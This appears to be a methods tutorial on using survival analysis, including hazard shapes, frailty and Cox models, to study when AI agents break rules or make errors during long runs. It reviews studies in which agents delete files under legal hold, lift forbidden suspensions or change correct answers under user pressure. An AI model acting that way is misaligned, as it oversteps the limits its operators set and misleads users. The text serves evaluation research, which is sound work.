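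For each task, Zhao uses pairs of runs to estimate the probability that two runs both succeed. If y of n runs succeed, the estimate is y(y − 1)/(n(n − 1)), so four successes in six runs give 12/30, or 0.40. Squaring the success rate would give 0.44, but this method overestimates the probability on average because the observed rate varies by chance. The analyst fits a logistic curve to the single-run successes, then fits the same curve to the pairs, letting only its position change, and calculates 1/k from the distance between the two curves.

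For any hazard shape, Weibull or not, if the average hazard up to time t never increases with t, the horizontal distance between the two curves is at least one doubling everywhere. A distance of less than one doubling is therefore evidence against a flat or falling hazard, though it does not prove that the hazard rises at every point.

The same identity works for the time to a first violation, and agent logs suit it better than horizon data because they record the step at which each violation occurred. In the opening example, 63% of runs are clean after step 10 and 47% after step 20. Suppose the evaluator runs each task twice. If risk differs only between tasks and each task's hazard is flat, both runs are clean after step 10 in 47% of tasks, the same as the share of single runs clean after step 20. If all tasks are alike and the hazard really falls, both runs are clean after step 10 in 0.63²,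 or about 40%, of tasks. The share is also about 40% if risk varies from run to run rather than from task to task, so this comparison cannot separate a falling hazard from frailty that varies between runs.

### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases of run-level data, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. The releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the newer one is not an independent replication. The analysis covers 33 models in TH1.0 and 20 in TH1.1. The 95% intervals come from resampling whole families of related tasks. A model counts as a frontier model in a release if its 50% horizon there is at least 100 minutes, which gives five in TH1.0 and ten in TH1.1.

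No model's interval for 1/k lies entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs provide no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. Many of the intervals include 1, however, so they are compatible with either a falling or a rising hazard.

For frontier models the estimates mostly point to k above 1. The table counts the models whose interval for 1/k lies entirely below 1:

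| Runs or tasks in the analysis | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs, main analysis | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with human times measured by baseline runs | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | could not be estimated | 0 of 6 |

A batch is a group of runs with gaps of less than an hour between starts. For the five frontier models in TH1.0, the cross-batch estimates of 1/k range from 0.24 to 0.43, which corresponds to k between 2.3 and 4.1. In TH1.1, only o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex have cross-batch intervals below 1. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 0.28 to 1.05, so it just includes 1, a flat hazard.

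The results for baseline-timed tasks are the main reason for caution. In TH1.1 the median estimate of 1/k over all eligible models is 0.66 in the main analysis, 0.78 for tasks with baseline times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. The models included differ slightly, but combining two sources of tasks may be part of why k looks so large. Zhao considers errors in human times and changes in the mix of tasks as explanations but cannot establish either. Smaller task sets also widen the intervals, so the zeros in the table do not show that k is 1.

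The fitted slope β is slightly above 1 for two frontier models in TH1.0, o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11). Under the statistical model, a slope above 1 implies a rising hazard even without repeated runs, but Zhao gives no interval for β.

Merlet Echavarría, whose preprint Zhao cites, used the same data to find the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. The single-run horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. If the hazard were flat in every task, the single-run horizon would be four times as long. The observed ratio corresponds to 1/k of about 0.6, close to the median in Zhao's main analysis.

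### The assumptions behind these estimates

Each estimate of k rests on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Zhao's examples show how far a violation of each one can move the result:

| Assumption | What could break it | Effect on the estimate of 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one task are independent | Shared infrastructure; nearly deterministic sampling | A leftover correlation of 0.1 turns a true 0.5 into 0.37 |
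| The number of runs per task is unrelated to its difficulty | More reruns of hard long tasks | Two examples turn a true 1 into 1.14 and 1.73 |
| The spread of difficulty is the same at every task length | Short and long tasks from different sources | Two examples turn a true 0.5 into 0.70 and 0.32 |
| Human times are accurate | Noise in the recorded times | Up to 11% too large in the examples, or no change, depending on the type of error |
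| Nobody selected tasks by outcome | Dropping tasks that all or none of the other models solve | Turns a true 1 into 1.69 |
| The single-run curve is log-logistic | Any other shape | Direction and size unknown |
| The first hour of a long task is like a one-hour task | Difficulty that grows faster than human time | The estimate stays the same, but k no longer describes change during a task |

Correlated runs are the most serious threat to the finding of rising hazards because they bias the estimate in that direction. If a server fault makes all runs in one batch fail, the agreement between them looks like a difference in difficulty. Using pairs from different batches removes this problem, but not the effect of causes that all batches share. In TH1.1, a leftover correlation of at least 0.26 would be needed to raise a frontier model's estimate to 1, and the correlation within batches appears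 to be smaller. For the TH1.0 frontier models, the estimated correlation is too uncertain to rule out values that would matter, so the cross-batch results are the ones to rely on. The test for correlation is also weak, detecting a problem in only 5% to 13% of simulations with a true correlation of 0.1.

Noise in the human times mostly makes 1/k too large, which hides a rising hazard. Task selection can push the estimate in either direction.

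The meaning of k depends on the last assumption in the table, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. METR observes each task at only one length, so a k above 1 could mean that agents become more likely to fail as they work. It could also mean that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for the agent, even if the hazard stays flat throughout each task. The large estimates make the second explanation more plausible. With k = 4, the hazard two hours into a task would be eight times the hazard one hour in, which is a very steep rise to attribute to something like growing carelessness. Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs of each.

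### Experiments that follow errors within a task

Controlled experiments can avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose the task and its length. The three below measure mistakes in simple, repetitive work. None involves a rule that the model might have an incentive to break, so their designs are more useful than their hazard rates.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The paper tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of several sizes, without extended reasoning, on 100 samples. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

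Their single-turn accuracy measures whether the model updated the total correctly, regardless of whether the previous total was right. It declined over the turns, and since every run contributes to every turn, the decline cannot come from risky runs dropping out. But the measure is not a hazard, because it combines error-free runs with runs that already contain mistakes.

To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the conversation history themselves, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn. Larger models lost less, and non-reasoning models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further in models of every size, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with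 reasoning switched on did not show this effect.

The correct-history condition is a good design for studying violations because it keeps risky runs in the comparison. In an ordinary log, these runs tend to break a rule early, so the runs still at risk at step 100 are a selected group. The condition instead gives every run the same clean history up to step 100. However, the agent did not produce that history, and an agent that would have broken a rule at step 5 might behave differently after reading 99 steps of good conduct attributed to it.

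*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how success changes as the same task gets longer. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to shift letters in the alphabet, add long integers, or multiply strings of operators from quantum mechanics. Most lengths were tested with about 100 problems, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole sequence was correct. If the error rate per position were constant, the logarithm of the success rate would fall linearly with length. It fell faster than that for all 19 combinations of model and task, and the success rate dropped to one half at lengths between 7 and 344 positions, depending on the combination.

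Among the alternatives fitted, a "stretched exponential" was best on 14 of the 19 curves. This is the Weibull survival function, here with a shape parameter above 1, which means the risk rises. Frailty is not a plausible explanation for the rise, because averaging over problems with different constant error rates makes the pooled risk fall. The evidence for a rising risk is therefore stronger, since pooling could be hiding an even steeper rise.

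But Hou and colleagues scored whole sequences and did not record where the first error occurred. The model sees the full length of the problem before it starts, so its error rate could depend on that length. Suppose that the error rate is the same at every position but higher in longer sequences, at 0.5% per position for 50 positions and 1% for 100. The success rates would be 78% and 37%, and the fitted k would be 2, although no sequence has a rising hazard. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied an operator string in two or three parts, the length at which it succeeded half of the time rose from about 80 to 136 and 155, respectively. Shorter pieces would help whether the hazard rises within each sequence or is constant but higher in longer ones. The position of each first error would distinguish these explanations.

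Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, logged every step. The model, Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per step. For each record it had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals, add two integers and copy a random token. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran 20 random ledgers on each of two machines and estimated a separate hazard for each type of mistake:

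| Type of mistake | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–400 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or false duplicate | 7 first errors in 3,713 steps at risk (0.19%) | 12 in 1,063 (1.1%) |
| Wrong running count | none | none |

The rise in duplicates was almost the same on the second machine, from 0.16% to 1.1%. Mistakes in copying the code or adding the integers occurred at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step throughout. The rate in the second half was 1.3 times the rate in the first (interval 0.82 to 2.3), which is consistent with both a flat hazard and a doubled one.

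Seven of the 20 runs had already made a duplicate error by step 200. If the runs differed in risk, the 13 that remained would tend to be the safer ones, which would lower the pooled hazard. The hazard still rose sixfold, so selection makes the rise more convincing. When Serval counted all duplicate errors, including those after the first, the rate rose about ninefold. That count avoids selection because runs stay in it after their first error, but earlier errors in the history may have caused some of the later ones.

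Most of the rise seems to come from a change in the work. Codes can repeat after a gap of 150 or 300 steps only late in the ledger, and the model missed 28 of the 160 such repeats after step 200. At gaps of 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so it did not get worse at recognizing repeats over the same gap. It also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 opportunities before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. Serval cannot separate the effects of elapsed steps, context length and the number of codes to remember. A rising violation hazard in an agent log could likewise mean that later steps contain harder choices, and an analyst can tell only by recording what the agent had to do at each step.

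The separate hazards also react differently to the same disturbance. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the running count, which had been perfect, failed in all 20 runs on both machines. The effect on copying and adding was much smaller and could have been zero. An earlier version of the analysis allowed only one error label per step, so once the count was wrong, it labeled every later step "counter" and dropped any other errors on those steps. A log that records only the most serious violation at each step loses the other violations in the same way.

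Repeated runs would have been of little use with these settings, because Serval used deterministic sampling. When the same five ledgers were run three times each, the number of errors was identical every time. Comparing pairs of identical runs would put 1/k near zero and suggest a steeply rising hazard, whatever the true hazard was. An evaluator who wants to estimate k from pairs needs to run the agent at its normal sampling settings and check that the repeats differ.

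Runs of Qwen3-32B, the largest model that Serval tested, varied widely. Of its 20 runs, five made a mistake of some kind within the first 25 steps and six made none in 400 steps. The pooled hazard was therefore at least 1% per step in the first 25 steps and less than 0.4% afterwards. Only two of the 8B model's 20 runs were in either group. Because each ledger had only one run, the data can't show whether the 32B model became less likely to make mistakes as it worked or whether some ledgers were harder for it. The difference between the two models was also not significant under the study's strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

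## Cox models with covariates that change during a run

In Serval's ledger, the step number, the context and the list of codes to remember all grew together, so the data could not separate their effects. A regression can separate such effects if enough runs differ in one of them at the same step. The usual choice for event times is the Cox model, which the statistician David Cox proposed in 1972. It multiplies a hazard common to all runs by a factor that depends on each run's covariates:

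h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + …)

The *baseline hazard* h₀(t) is the hazard at step t of a run whose covariates are all zero, and it can have any shape. The covariates x, such as context length, may change from step to step. Raising a covariate with coefficient β by one unit multiplies the hazard by exp(β), called the *hazard ratio*. The basic model assumes *proportional hazards*, meaning that this ratio is the same at every step.

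### Comparing the violating run with the others at risk

Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026), in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, describe the method as a lottery. Every violation is a drawing among the runs in the risk set, and a run holds more tickets the higher its covariates push its hazard. The probability that run i is the one that breaks the rule at step t is

exp(βxᵢ(t)) / Σ exp(βxⱼ(t)), with the sum over all runs j at risk at step t

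The baseline hazard multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum, so it cancels. The product of these probabilities over all violations is the *partial likelihood*, and the estimate of β is the value that maximizes it.

This example uses the eight-run log with an invented covariate, which is whether the context is long (at least 50,000 tokens) when the step begins. The hazard ratio for a long context relative to a short one is r.

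| Step | Runs at risk | Runs at risk with a long context | Runs that violate | Term in the partial likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | A, G | A | r/(2r + 6) |
| 7 | 6 | B, D, G | B, C | r/(3r + 3)² |
| 12 | 3 | D, G | D | r/(2r + 1) |

If context length had no effect on the hazard (r = 1), run A would have a 1 in 8 chance of being the violator at step 3. If a long context tripled the hazard (r = 3), the chance would be 3 in 12. The product of the three terms is largest at r = 3.7, but the 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 39, so the effect is still almost unknown after four violations.

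Step 7 has a *tie*, because B and C both break a rule there and the log does not show which came first. The term in the table uses Breslow's approximation, which treats the two violations as separate draws from the full risk set. Efron's approximation reduces the second denominator to account for the run that has already left the risk set, and here it happens to give the same estimate. The exact method uses the probability that B and C are the two violators out of the 15 possible pairs, which is r/(3r² + 9r + 3), and it raises the estimate to 4.1. The approximations are close to the exact answer when the violating runs are a small share of the risk set, as they usually are when the hazard is 1% or 2% per step.

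Agent logs count time in whole steps, so ties are common, and a discrete-time regression on the run-and-step table is often more natural than a Cox model. With a separate intercept for each step, the complementary log-log regression estimates the same hazard ratio as a Cox model. The logistic version that Bogdanov and colleagues used estimates an odds ratio, as does a Cox model with the exact treatment of ties. In both regressions, the step intercepts replace h₀(t), and steps without violations don't affect the estimate of β.

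### Splitting a run where its covariates change

Software for the Cox model reads the data from a *start-stop table*, in which each row covers a stretch of steps with constant covariates. Suppose that run D's context grows by 10,000 tokens per step, from 10,000 at the start of step 1 to 80,000 at the start of step 8. The software then compacts it, so that step 9 begins with 20,000 tokens. Growth continues at the same rate, and at step 12, with 50,000 tokens in the context, the agent breaks a rule:

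| Start | Stop | Long context | Compactions so far | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row excludes its start step and includes its stop step, so the second row covers steps 5 to 8. Covariates take their value at the beginning of a row, and any violation happens at the end. Run D now has four rows, but it enters the comparison at any given step only once, so the rows need no correction for correlation, as Therneau and colleagues point out. Repeated runs of the same task still need that correction, as do rows from a run with repeated violations.

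Each covariate value in the table may use only what has already happened. For example, the context length for step 12 must be the length the model read before acting, without the tokens it wrote while breaking the rule. If the log records the context length only every ten steps, the analyst should carry the last value forward, because interpolating linearly to the next value would use a future measurement.

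A run also belongs in the risk set only while the log would have captured a violation. Therneau and colleagues describe a transplant study whose staff stopped following patients after three years, while a state register kept reporting deaths. The survival curve was 0.9 at three years and fell to zero by the fifth, because only patients who died had any later data. An operator who keeps complete logs past step 100 only for runs with a violation would produce the same drop.

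### Hazard ratios and the shape of the hazard

The partial likelihood depends only on the order of the violations and on the covariates of the runs at risk at each one, so a hazard ratio does not show whether the risk of a violation rises during a run. If the violations in the eight-run log had come at steps 30, 70 and 1,200 instead of 3, 7 and 12, with the same runs at risk and the same covariates, the estimate of r would still be 3.7.

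To see the shape, the analyst has to estimate the baseline. At each step, this is the number of violations divided by the sum of the hazard ratios of the runs at risk. With r = 3.7, it gives:

| Step | Raw hazard | Estimated hazard with a short context |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| 12 | 0.333 | 0.120 |

From step 3 to step 12, the raw hazard rises 2.7-fold and the baseline hazard only 1.6-fold, because the share of long contexts in the risk set grows from a quarter to two thirds. With so few events, both rises could be due to chance. The gap between the two columns is the relevant figure for whether shorter contexts would remove the rise.

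A Cox model cannot estimate the effect of step number as a covariate, because all runs in a risk set are at the same step and the term cancels just as the baseline does. In the discrete-time regression, the analyst can replace the separate intercepts with the term b × log(t − ½) and keep the covariates. A positive b then indicates that the hazard rises with step number among runs with equal covariates.

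A Cox model can, however, include the product of a covariate and the logarithm of time. *Meta-analysis and network meta-analysis of time-to-event outcomes with non-proportional hazards* (2026) uses this form to let a treatment's hazard ratio change during a trial:

hazard ratio at time t = exp(β₁ + β₂ log t)

With β₁ = log 4 and β₂ = −0.3, a covariate multiplies the hazard by 4 at step 1, by 2 at step 10 and by 1 at step 100. The covariate's effect shrinks as the run goes on, but the hazard itself may not fall, because the baseline hazard could be rising.

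The standard check on proportional hazards uses *Schoenfeld residuals*. For each violation, the residual is the covariate of the violating run minus the average covariate among the runs at risk, weighted by their fitted hazards. At step 3, the fitted probability that the violating run has a long context is 0.55. Run A has one, so the residual is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. If the hazard ratio is constant, the residuals scatter around zero throughout the run. A trend suggests that the ratio changes.

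Therneau and colleagues describe 137 lung-cancer patients, each with a score for how well they could function. At first, a patient at the lower quartile had roughly 5.7 times the risk of death of one at the upper quartile, but by 200 days the score's effect had almost vanished. One possible reason is that a six-month-old score is out of date. Another is that the weakest patients had already died. Patients with low scores made up 28% of the group at the start and 4% of the survivors at 200 days. An instruction at the top of an agent's prompt could likewise seem to lose its effect because it has receded in the context, or because the runs that were going to ignore it have already done so. A single average hazard ratio hides either change, but separate ratios for the early, middle and late parts of the run are a simple way to show it.

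### Covariates that mislead in agent logs

If every run adds 2,000 tokens per step, all runs at risk at the same step have the same context length, so the covariate cancels and β cannot be estimated. The effect of context length can be estimated only when runs at the same step differ in it, and the meaning of the estimate depends on why they differ. Suppose hard tasks have a hazard of 3% per step and add 8,000 tokens per step, while easy tasks have a hazard of 1% and add 4,000. At step 10, the hard runs have 80,000 tokens and the easy runs have 40,000. A Cox model would attribute the threefold difference in hazard to context length, although it comes from the tasks. The analyst can *stratify* by task, which gives each task its own baseline hazard and compares runs only within a task. In this example, β then cannot be estimated, because runs of the same task always have the same context length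 at the same step.

Parametric models can hide this problem. A regression with log(t) and context length will return an estimate for each even if the context grows by the same amount in every run, because a straight line and a logarithm have different shapes. These estimates then depend entirely on the assumption that the baseline follows log(t). An evaluator could get better evidence by deliberately making context lengths differ between runs, for instance by compacting at a random step or, as Serval did, by inserting irrelevant text into some runs.

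Some covariates are produced by the agent itself, such as failed tool calls, blocked attempts and signs of frustration in the reasoning. These may lie on the causal path from the factor under study to the violation. Suppose a failed tool call raises the hazard of a violation from 1% to 3% per step. Under one prompt, half of the runs have had a failed call by step 10, and under a better prompt only 20% have. The average hazards at that step are then 2.0% and 1.4%, so the better prompt lowers the hazard by 30%. A Cox model that adjusts for failed calls would find a hazard ratio of 1 between the prompts, because the better prompt lowers the hazard only by preventing failed calls. Leaving the covariate out gives the total effect of the prompt, which is what an evaluator normally wants to know.

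Earlier violations raise the same difficulty. In an analysis of first violations, every run still at risk has had none, so only models for repeated violations can use the number of earlier violations as a covariate. If the analysis counts only completed violations, the number of blocked attempts does vary between runs at risk, but a blocked attempt may be a sign that a run is risky rather than a cause of later violations.

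*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) fits a Cox model with three covariates that change during a run. The event is a research agent's first correct prediction, and each covariate switches from 0 to 1 when the agent first encounters a particular kind of leaked benchmark material. The coding uses no future information, but it marks a leak as having occurred *by* turn t. When the leak and the correct prediction fall in the same turn, the analyst must check that the leak came first. The agent also finds the leaks through its own searching, so the paper rightly calls the hazard ratios associations.

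A covariate can also be an early part of the event itself. Therneau and colleagues mention a variable recording that the family has been called for a final visit, which predicts death very well because the patient is already dying. In an agent log, a judge's flag for suspicious reasoning one step before a forbidden payment may be the first half of the violation. Therneau repeats analyses with the key covariates delayed by one or two weeks, and the results often change substantially. For agent logs, a delay of a few steps would serve the same purpose. If the effect disappears, the covariate was marking a violation already in progress.

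Summaries of the whole run, such as total tool calls, maximum context length and whether the run was ever compacted, depend on how long the run lasted. For example, suppose the hazard is a constant 2% per step, runs are limited to 60 steps, a monitor ends each run at its first violation, and compaction happens after step 30. About 45% of runs break a rule before they can be compacted, and about 45% of the compacted runs break one later. A table would show violations in 100% of the uncompacted runs and 45% of the compacted runs, although compaction has no effect.

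Medical researchers have made this mistake many times. Therneau and colleagues took real lung-cancer data and randomly assigned an imaginary "response" to treatment, with a 5% chance at each monthly visit. Comparing patients who ever responded with those who never did produced a hazard ratio of 1.9 (p < 0.001), because patients who died early had fewer chances to respond. A breast-cancer study grouped patients by the share of planned chemotherapy they eventually received, and found a strong benefit of high doses because patients who died early could not finish the course. Using the share of the dose planned *up to the last visit* is still biased. Doctors reduced doses mostly in later cycles, so long survivors had lower shares and the drug appeared harmful. In both examples, the remedy is a covariate that records only the history so far, such as the dose to date or a response indicator that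 stays at 0 until the response occurs.

### Changed answers over eight turns

Li and colleagues used Cox models with changing covariates to study changed answers in language models. Their data cover 36,951 turns from nine language models answering 700 questions on multiple subjects from the MT-Consistency benchmark. After a correct first answer, a scripted user pushed back with lines such as "Are you sure?", an appeal to expertise or an insult. The event in this study is a changed answer, which is not a rule violation.

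The covariates of interest measure how much the user's messages change in meaning, a property the researchers call drift. They turn each message into a vector and take one minus the cosine similarity between two vectors as the distance. *Prompt-to-prompt drift* is the distance between the current message and the previous one. *Context-to-prompt drift* is the distance between the current message and the average of all earlier ones, and *cumulative drift* is the running total of prompt-to-prompt drift. The Cox model also contains prompt length, the language model, the subject and the difficulty of the question. In a version that lets the effect of drift vary between language models, the hazard ratios are:

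| Covariate | Hazard ratios |
|---|---|
| Prompt-to-prompt drift | 4.6 (GPT-4o), 3.2 (Llama 4), 2.8 (Qwen), 2.3 (GPT-OSS), 1.2 (Gemini) |
| Context-to-prompt drift | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Cumulative drift | 0.2 to 0.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that abrupt shifts are "catastrophic" and that cumulative drift protects, perhaps because a model adapts to a conversation that has already shifted several times. The results don't establish either claim. The user's messages after the opening question come from eight fixed templates, so drift at a given turn depends mostly on which template follows which, and the Cox model has no covariate for the template. The high hazard ratio for abrupt drift may therefore reflect how persuasive certain templates are more than how much the meaning shifts.

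The two drift measures also overlap. Cumulative drift includes the current jump, so the combined term can be written as

β₁ × (current jump) + β₂ × (total drift so far) = (β₁ + β₂) × (current jump) + β₂ × (earlier drift)

If both hazard ratios refer to the same unit of distance, the effect of a new jump is thus their product. For Gemini, that is 1.2 times a value between 0.2 and 0.8, which is below 1, so a new jump would lower the risk. The large ratios for the other models also shrink.

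The protective ratio for earlier drift could arise without any adaptation. Suppose half of the conversations never fail, and the other half are fragile, failing 60% of the time after an abrupt message and 20% after a gentle one. All conversations get a gentle message on the second turn. Among those that began with an abrupt message, 40 fragile conversations remain for every 100 that never fail, so 5.7% fail at the second turn. Among those that began with a gentle one, 80 fragile conversations remain for every 100 that never fail, so 8.9% fail. Earlier drift gets a hazard ratio of 0.64 because the abrupt first message removed more of the fragile conversations before the second turn. The study's baseline Cox model has a frailty term for such differences, but the equation for the version that produced the ratios above has none.

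One comparison in the study contradicts the protective effect of cumulative drift. Conversations in the top quartile of cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 turns, against more than 7.8 for the low-risk group, whereas a protective effect should make them last longest. However, it is unclear how the groups were defined. The accompanying table gives a different high-risk median for most of the fitted models, from 4.1 to 4.6, which suggests that each model's own predictions at least partly defined the groups. Medians like 4.2 also cannot come directly from a Kaplan–Meier curve with whole turns. The contradiction is a good reason to distrust the protective effect, but the quartile result is too poorly defined to establish that drift does harm.

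The study's own diagnostics count against constant hazard ratios:

| Covariates | p-value, Cox model without interactions | p-value, Cox model with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-prompt drift | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| Context-to-prompt drift | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Cumulative drift | 0.156 | 0.089 |
| Interactions between language model and drift | – | 0.003 |
| Length | 0.234 | 0.187 |

Small p-values in the proportional hazards checks are evidence that an effect changes over the turns. In an appendix, the paper therefore treats the hazard ratios for drift as descriptive averages and bases its main conclusions on other models. The failed checks do not support the inference, made in the discussion, that the risk of failure accelerates. They test whether the hazard ratio between conversations stays constant, and a Cox model allows the baseline hazard to rise, fall or do both.

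The models that Li and colleagues prefer are *accelerated failure time* models, in which covariates stretch or compress the time to failure:

log T = μ + σε

Here μ is a weighted sum of covariates and ε is random noise, whose distribution determines whether T is Weibull, log-normal or log-logistic. Each conversation has one T and one set of covariates, so its drift history has to be reduced to a conversation-level summary. If that summary is a total that stops growing when the conversation fails, longer conversations get larger totals simply because they last longer. Drift then looks protective, for the same reason that chemotherapy looked better than it was. The Cox results avoid this particular problem because the model compares conversations at the same turn.

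The predictions also show other signs of problems. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome, so lower is better. Predicting a 50% chance of survival for every conversation would score 0.25.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 7 | Turn 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, without interactions | 0.123 | 0.366 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.344 |
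| Weibull | 0.123 | 0.267 | 0.120 | 0.027 | 0.180 |
| Log-normal | 0.122 | 0.265 | 0.116 | 0.000 | 0.180 |
| Log-logistic | 0.121 | 0.266 | 0.140 | 0.062 | 0.187 |

A score of 0.000 at turn 8 would mean that the log-normal model predicted the outcome of every conversation perfectly. No valid forecast of a language model's answers under pressure is that accurate, so either the covariates reveal the outcome or every conversation scored at turn 8 has the same outcome, leaving nothing to predict. Without turn 8, the three parametric models all average between 0.20 and 0.21.

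The Cox model does worse than the constant 50% forecast from turn 3 on. But it ranks conversations by risk nearly as well as the other models, ordering 86% of comparable pairs correctly against 87% for the Weibull model. So the problem is probably how the researchers turned the hazard ratios into survival probabilities. This is difficult when covariates change, because a forecast for turn 8 needs the drift values of turns that have not happened yet. The proportional hazards assumption cannot explain the gap, because a Weibull accelerated failure time model also has covariates that multiply the hazard by a constant factor.

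In the version of the study that appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Li and colleagues also turned an accelerated failure time model into a monitor that scores a conversation after every turn. According to the abstract, the monitor flags most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alerts. Such early warning would be valuable for agents too. But a model trained on summaries of complete conversations gets only a partial summary when it scores a conversation after two turns, and the small total may resemble that of a conversation that failed early. The nine language models also differ in how easily they fail, so the right baseline is a simple monitor that uses only the model's identity and the turn number.

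### Randomising an earlier decision

An experiment can answer questions that a regression on logs leaves open. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's own correct decision makes it more likely to break a rule later. The agent works through a queue of ten requests, such as deleting files, and can act, skip or ask the user on each one. The seventh item is off limits, for example because a file is under an active legal hold. In one version of the queue, the third item is a *look-alike*, a file whose legal hold has been lifted, so deleting it is correct. In the other, it is an ordinary file. The two queues are otherwise identical.

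In a log, the corresponding covariate would be whether the agent has already released a look-alike. Runs with an earlier release may involve a laxer agent or a messier task, and the Cox model would mix these differences with the effect of the release. Here the researchers choose which queue contains the look-alike and make the comparison at the same step, after the same amount of work.

| Model | Violations after an ordinary item | Violations after a look-alike | Runs per version | Look-alike released |
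|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 5.5% | 52.9% | 1,536 | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% | 192 | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% | 192 | 100% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 22.4% | 32.8% | 192 | 95% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0% | 0.3% | 1,536 | 100% |

The violation rate rose in all 13 open-weight models, but the main table reports each model at the decoding setting where the effect was largest. At the one setting common to all 13, the effect is clear in eight models. In the other five, it is clear only with different sampling settings or larger samples.

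Tian and colleagues keep every run in the version it was assigned to, even if the agent did not release the look-alike. This practice is called *intention to treat*. An agent that releases the look-alike may be laxer to begin with, so dropping the other runs would bring back the confounding that the design removes. Keeping them dilutes the effect of a release. For Qwen3.5-4B, the difference of 29 points comes from a group in which the agent released the look-alike in only 66% of runs. If the look-alike matters only when the agent releases it, the effect among those runs is about 44 points.

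To test whether the agent copies its own earlier action, the researchers took runs in which it had released the look-alike, replaced that release in the history with a skip or a question to the user, and let the model continue. In all seven models of the pooled test, the edit made the agent more likely to take the substituted action on the restricted item. The same edit at an ordinary item changed the rate of skipping only about a fifth as much. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, which suggests that the agent repeats its earlier action without checking the new item.

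Other variations are useful for choosing how to code such a covariate. Four look-alikes raised the violation rate hardly more than one, and a look-alike eight items back still had an effect:

| Model | No look-alike | One, directly before | One, eight items before | Four, directly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 15% | 22% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 4% | 23% | 8% |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 6% | 54% | 59% | 63% |
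| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 34% | 62% | 57% | 65% |

Each cell contains only 96 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the pattern supports using an indicator that switches on at the first look-alike and stays on, rather than a count or an effect that fades after a few steps. Violations were also more common when the permitted request was more similar to the restricted one. When Nemotron-3.5 faced a restricted refund of 2,400 dollars, it violated the rule in 10% of runs after approving a permitted refund of 210 dollars, and in 58% after approving one of 2,150 dollars.

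The experiment also shows why frailty matters for repeated attempts. Qwen3.5-4B released the restricted item in 30% of runs after a look-alike. At that rate, ten independent requests would produce at least one release 97% of the time. But when Tian and colleagues sent new restricted items ten times each, always in a fresh session, the agent released an item at least once in only 45% of cases. It was very likely to release some items and hardly ever released others.

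Violations in the main experiment are not quite breaches of a stated rule, because the task prompt does not state the restriction and the agent has to infer from a file's tag that it should not delete the file. Two judge models did agree that releasing the restricted item was wrong in every case. To test a stated rule, the researchers repeated the experiment in the telephone-company setting of τ²-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents, and added to its policy that the agent may not lift a line's suspension after the contract has ended. When the agent had first correctly lifted a similar suspension, forbidden lifts rose from 18 to 237 of 384 runs for Nemotron-3.5, and from 2 to 19 of 768 for Qwen3.5-9B. The two other models also broke the rule more often, and all four ran with reasoning switched on.

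Each queue in the main experiment has only one restricted item, always at position seven, so the experiment measures an effect only at that step. To measure a hazard over the whole run, researchers would need to place restricted items at many positions and randomize both the position and the history before it.

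## Models for repeated violations in the same run

Every method so far follows a run only until its first violation. But an agent that pays one unsigned invoice may go on to pay two more, and a complete log records all three payments. Statisticians call events that can happen several times to the same subject *recurrent events*. The methods for analyzing them come mostly from medicine, for conditions such as asthma, and from engineering, for machines that can fail again after repair.

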